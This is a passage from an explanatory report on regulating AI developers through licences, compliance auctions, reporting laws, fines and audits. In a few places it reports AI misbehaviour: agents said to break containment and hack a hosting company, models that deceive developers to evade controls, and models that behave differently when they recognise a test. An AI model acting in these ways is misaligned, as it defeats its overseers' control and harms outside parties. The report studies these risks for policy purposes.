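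Another experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. The non-compliant provider trained a standard image classifier. The compliant provider used a method that focuses on the groups a model gets wrong, which makes the model rely less on backgrounds. The regulator prohibited the standard classifier and all mixtures of it with random guessing. It set the fee at 15 and the cap at 250.

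The regulator used the first 300 samples to find the closest prohibited distribution. The licence was based on how well the provider's model explained the data compared with that distribution. After the first 300 samples, the compliant provider's revenue grew to the cap of 250, while the non-compliant provider never recovered its fee of 15. Almost all the difference came from hard photographs, such as waterbirds on land, because the two models performed about equally on easy ones.

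This is a favourable test, because the regulator had the non-compliant provider's model and put it in the prohibited set. A real regulator would have to exclude models it had never seen. Singh and colleagues also could not just require a minimum accuracy on the worst group, because that rule fails their own condition.

The remaining experiment concerns fairness. A model gives a favourable decision to 10% of one group and to a larger share of another, and the rule requires the gap between these shares to be below 0.6. This rule isn't convex either, because a provider can mix two models with large but opposite biases and get no gap. The regulator therefore takes one person from each group, records 1 if their decisions differ and 0 otherwise, and lets the provider bet that the average of these records is below 0.6.

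Providers with a gap of 0.6 or more cannot expect to profit, but the substitute also deters some compliant providers. Two people's decisions can differ by chance, so the recorded average is higher than the gap. In this simulation, the average equals 0.18 plus 0.8 times the gap, so it reaches 0.6 at a gap of 0.525. Compliant providers with gaps between 0.525 and 0.6 therefore cannot expect to profit. Singh and colleagues found that a provider with a gap of 0.5 may also stay out, while one with a gap of 0.45 enters. With the best stakes, revenue grows by about 0.08% per pair of people at a gap of 0.5 and by 0.74% at 0.45.

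### Paying for more than the minimum

These licences mainly determine who enters the market. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, want developers to make their models safer than the law requires. They observe that if a regulator approves every model above a safety threshold, developers have no reason to spend more than they need to reach that threshold.

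In the auction, each developer chooses how much to spend on compliance and submits its model. The regulator rejects models below the threshold and approves the rest. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because developers who lose do not get their spending back.

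Let $p$ be the cost of reaching the threshold, $v$ the value of the premium to a developer, and $F(v)$ the share of developers who value it less. In equilibrium, a developer that takes part spends

$$b = p + v\,F(v) - \int_0^v F(z)\,dz .$$

If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this simplifies to $p + v^2$. A developer that values the premium at 0.3 wins it 60% of the time, for an average gain of 0.18, and spends an extra 0.09. Because of the remaining 0.09, the developer would take part even if the right to sell its model were worth slightly less than the cost of compliance.

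Bornstein and colleagues report that, compared with a bare threshold, the auction raises spending on compliance by more than 20% and participation by more than 15%. They calculated both figures from the equilibrium formulas, assuming two distributions of developers' values. The auction hardly changes participation when compliance is very cheap or very expensive. Their experiment with real models supports only the assumption that compliance costs more as it improves. In that experiment, raising the share of minority faces in an image classifier's training data from 5% to 50% reduced a measure of unfairness from 22.55 to 9.38.

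The auction avoids the checklist problem because Bornstein and colleagues assume that a model's compliance is a single number. If there are several measures, the regulator combines them with weights, so a very safe result on one test can make up for a poor result on another. They also assume that the regulator measures compliance without sampling error. With a noisy test, a developer that aimed exactly at the threshold would fail about half the time, so many developers would spend more than the minimum even without a premium.

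The betting licence also gives providers some reason to exceed the bar, because better models reach the revenue cap sooner. Once a model is good enough to reach the cap almost every time, its provider gains nothing from improving it further. Under the auction, providers continue to gain from improvements as long as rivals are still competing for the premium.

### Revenue caps, rivals and private results

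The licences work only if the regulator can enforce the revenue cap. In the exam with 1,000 prompts per test, a provider with pass rates of 0.9 and 1 succeeds about 5% of the time. If a licence were worth 500 to that provider, perhaps because it would attract investors, its expected return would be about 24, so it would pay the fee of 15. Singh and colleagues also warn that shifting the burden of proof to providers may raise the cost of entry and strengthen large incumbents. They add that providers can tune models to narrow tests without removing their harmful capabilities.

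Neither design covers providers whose values depend on one another's private results. Singh and colleagues model one provider at a time and assume that other providers' actions do not affect its outcome. In the auction, developers compete for the premium, but each knows what approval is worth to it without seeing anyone else's tests. But if two companies build on the same open-weight model and one privately discovers a way around the model's safeguards, that result also affects the risks and value of the other company's product.

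The designs also elicit very little of what a provider knows. A provider that enters reveals that it expects to beat the bar. Its choice of licence may reveal nothing more, since Bates and colleagues show that a provider that cares only about average profit picks an all-or-nothing licence. With a single pass-or-fail test, every compliant provider would choose essentially the same one. In the auction, a developer's spending reflects how much it values the premium. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that a menu of tests at different prices can reveal part of an applicant's beliefs about its product, and scoring rules can elicit what a provider expects the sampled data to look like. But a provider that knows about a danger the regulator's prompts don't test for has no reason to mention it under any of these schemes.

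## Laws that require AI developers to report evaluation results

Reporting laws require developers to provide information about dangers that a regulator's own prompts might miss. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had comparable duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

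### What the four regimes require

The three state laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above \$500 million in the previous year. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than \$1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers don't have to report test results on other risks, such as bias or privacy.

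California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Its assessments of the risks from using its models internally stay confidential, but it must send summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

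The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar, but the confidential summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can add reporting duties by regulation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the published summaries to be machine-readable. From 2028, developers must also publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first among the states.

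The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers that sign it send a report on each new model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder for developers to show only the good answers. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate in some other way that they comply with the Act.

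| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Summaries with each new model | Summaries with each new model | Machine-readable summaries with each new model | A summary, if needed to limit risks |
| Results for the government only | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries | Full model report |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
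| Maximum penalty | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million | \$1 million, then \$3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can run its own tests |

The states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only a state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers face them, although the ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading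 information. The state laws do not mention incomplete information, though leaving out a bad result could make a summary misleading.

### Reports without an approval decision

None of the three state laws refers to mechanism design, so the comparisons below are inferences from the theory unless a source is cited. In all three states, a developer may release its model whatever its reports contain. Formally, this is a constant decision rule, which gives nobody a reason to lie. The checklist problem doesn't arise either, because no licence depends on passing several tests.

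But a developer cares how customers, investors, courts and legislators react to the published reports. The developer is therefore like the firm that can show or withhold a certificate, except that a summary is easier to slant. In the EU, the reports can also affect the Commission's decision whether to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

The 2006 impossibility theorem would be relevant if a regulator decided whether to allow releases using only the reports of several developers, each with several results that bear on the others' products. Its proof assumes that payments depend only on the reports, but fines for lying depend on outside evidence, so the theorem doesn't rule out honest reporting under these laws. Developers' incentive to report honestly depends mainly on the size of the fines and how often officials detect a lie.

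### A \$1 million fine

A developer can't expect to profit from a false report if the probability of detection times the total loss from being caught is at least as large as the gain. A developer with annual revenue of \$500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in \$1 million in less than 18 hours.

The figures below are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that hiding a bad result lets a developer release a model a month early, that the early release is worth 1% of the developer's annual revenue, and that a euro equals a dollar.

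| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | \$500 million | \$20 billion |
| Assumed gain from the early release | \$5 million | \$200 million |
| Highest first fine in the three states | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Highest fine in the EU | \$15 million | \$600 million |
| Detection rate at which the state fine deters | none | none |
| Detection rate at which the EU fine deters | 33% | 33% |

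Even if officials were certain to detect a lie, the smaller developer would still be \$4 million better off after paying the state fine. If they detect one lie in five, the total loss needed to deter lying is \$25 million for the smaller developer and \$1 billion for the larger one. A court might count each false statement as a separate violation, but it would have to find nine violations to reach \$25 million under the New York and Illinois limits. Otherwise the deterrent has to come from lost customers, damaged reputations and lawsuits under other laws.

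Earlier versions of the state laws had higher maximum fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from \$10 million to \$1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports cuts from \$10 million to \$1 million for a first violation and from \$30 million to \$3 million for later ones. A \$10 million fine would have deterred the smaller developer in the example at a detection rate of 50%, but it would not have deterred the larger one at any rate. The required detection rate under the EU's law is the same for both developers because the maximum fine grows with turnover. Actual fines may fall well below the maximum.

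### Who might notice a false report

New York is still building its enforcement staff. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November and was still recruiting for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers pay the oversight office's costs.

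Employees know far more than officials do. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. This could greatly raise the detection rate at little cost, since a false summary usually requires several people who have seen the real results to stay silent. But California's legislators removed contractors from the protection, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final New York law has no whistleblower provisions.

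An accident can also expose a false report, but the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state still opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026).

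In November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit alleges deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Still, the case shows that an incident can lead officials to examine a developer's earlier claims even when the duty to report did not apply. A danger that never causes a visible incident would not trigger such an inquiry.

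The reporting laws penalise developers only for failing to report harm, whereas the harm charge for the useful but dangerous product made them pay for the harm itself. An incident that causes \$1 billion of damage could cost a developer far more in court than the \$1 million fine for not reporting it. The states make honesty somewhat less risky by exempting incident reports from public records laws, but they may still share the reports with other authorities.

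### What developers disclose

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewed the safety disclosures of leading developers. It found that companies rarely evaluated their models both before and after adding mitigations, which are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also found that evaluation methods were not standardised and that reported results were often too vague to inform policy.

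Suppose two models each help with 1% of dangerous requests after their developers add safeguards. Without safeguards, the first would help with 60% and the second with 2%. A thief who copied the first model and removed its safeguards would have a much more useful tool than one who did the same with the second. A regulator needs the figure without safeguards to tell the models apart, and the figure with safeguards to tell whether the safeguards work. The state laws require summaries of results but do not specify whether they must come from before or after safeguards are added, so a developer can satisfy them with one figure.

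Developers can also choose which of many results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differed only by chance, the highest would be about two standard deviations too high on average. The ranking measures popularity, not safety, but the same selection could affect any test a developer can repeat in private.

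The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the index's criteria may explain part of the fall. All this evidence concerns what developers disclosed before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether a legal duty improves disclosure.

More uniform reports would let officials compare developers. None of the laws offers payments that depend on whether two developers' results match, but officials could question a strikingly good result if similar models did badly. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries so that others can verify claims more easily. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Developers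 can also check one another, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the findings.

Such comparisons require enough detail to repeat a test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law as first passed required developers to keep test records that would let third parties replicate the procedure. The final text does not include this requirement.

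### The incentive not to test

The theorems assume that firms already know their results, but AI developers must first decide what to look for. A duty to report bad results can discourage them from looking.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new test will reveal a dangerous ability. If the test does, the developer must report it and delay the release, which costs \$30 million. A clean result would reassure customers and bring in \$5 million. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, running it changes the developer's expected profit by

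$$0.8 \times 5 \; - \; 0.2 \times 30 \;=\; -2 \text{ million dollars,}$$

so the developer doesn't test. If it were free to hide a bad result and release the model anyway, the test would be worth \$4 million on average and the developer would run it. At least somebody would then know about the danger and could fix it.

In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that requiring sellers to disclose everything they know about a product's quality can discourage them from testing it. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad results, so the seller tests and reveals what it finds. If the law requires disclosure, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested, so the seller may choose not to test.

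The wording of the state laws leaves developers room to avoid running tests. Large developers must send the government a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. For new models, they must summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. A framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses danger thresholds, and the developer can be fined for not following it. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising fewer specific tests.

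One way to restore the incentive to test is to require evaluations, as the EU does, though officials must then judge whether the evaluations are good enough. Another is for customers or insurers to treat untested models as dangerous. In the example, the developer would run the test if skipping it cost more than \$2 million in lost business.

A developer can also test in earnest and still get the wrong answer. Its testers may miss an ability that a determined user would find, or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart therefore argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer would have to explain, for instance, why it believes that its tests cover the main threats and that its testers brought out the model's full abilities. If it could not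 justify its assumptions, it would have to stop development.

The paper does not address the incentive to avoid testing, but its proposal could reduce that incentive, because a developer with few tests would have a harder time justifying its conclusions. The proposal would also narrow the good-faith exception in the state laws. A developer that reports a clean result after a weak test may sincerely believe the result, and a court could judge whether that belief was reasonable only if it had a record of the developer's assumptions.

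### The case for reporting

Supporters of these laws expect reporting to help even if the reports are not perfectly honest. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) argues that developers hold much of the information others need to manage AI risks. It says that reporting to governments, other companies and civil society would help developers make better decisions and officials write more targeted rules.

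California's law, SB 53, grew out of a similar argument. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened experts whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

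This is a reasonable defence if the reports serve mainly to inform future policy, because a roughly honest report can still reveal a trend. Reporting also puts a developer's claims on record, where employees, journalists or evidence from a later accident can contradict them. A regulator deciding on individual releases would need more reliable figures. California has so far relied more on trust than on verification, since SB 53 requires no audits and gives officials no power to test models themselves. Singer and colleagues say the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

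### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a step from transparency to verification. The developer hires the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, which include following its own framework and not making misleading statements. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests, and the state receives only a redacted copy of the report.

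An earlier version of SB 53 also included audits. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, they would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given the industry two years less.

The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to doubt that the Illinois safeguards will be enough. Illinois requires none of the measures that together reduced false readings in Gujarat, such as random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat measurements. It bans fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. An auditor that expected to earn \$1 million a year from a client for another five years could lose \$5 million by writing a critical report. But AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than the auditors in Gujarat did, especially if they have several large clients.

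The dispute over who should pay extends well beyond Illinois. Several proposals would have governments license private organisations to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under the current proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who might gain from being lenient.

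According to the essay, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. A California bill to shield certified developers from liability lawsuits failed.

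The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risks must pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to examine the evidence carefully. This resembles the mechanisms that settle payments after outcomes are observed, and it gives the insurer a stake that an auditor lacks. Insurance would work best for accidents that are common enough to price and small enough to insure. An insurer whose policy pays at most \$200 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cause \$1 billion of damage or \$10 billion.
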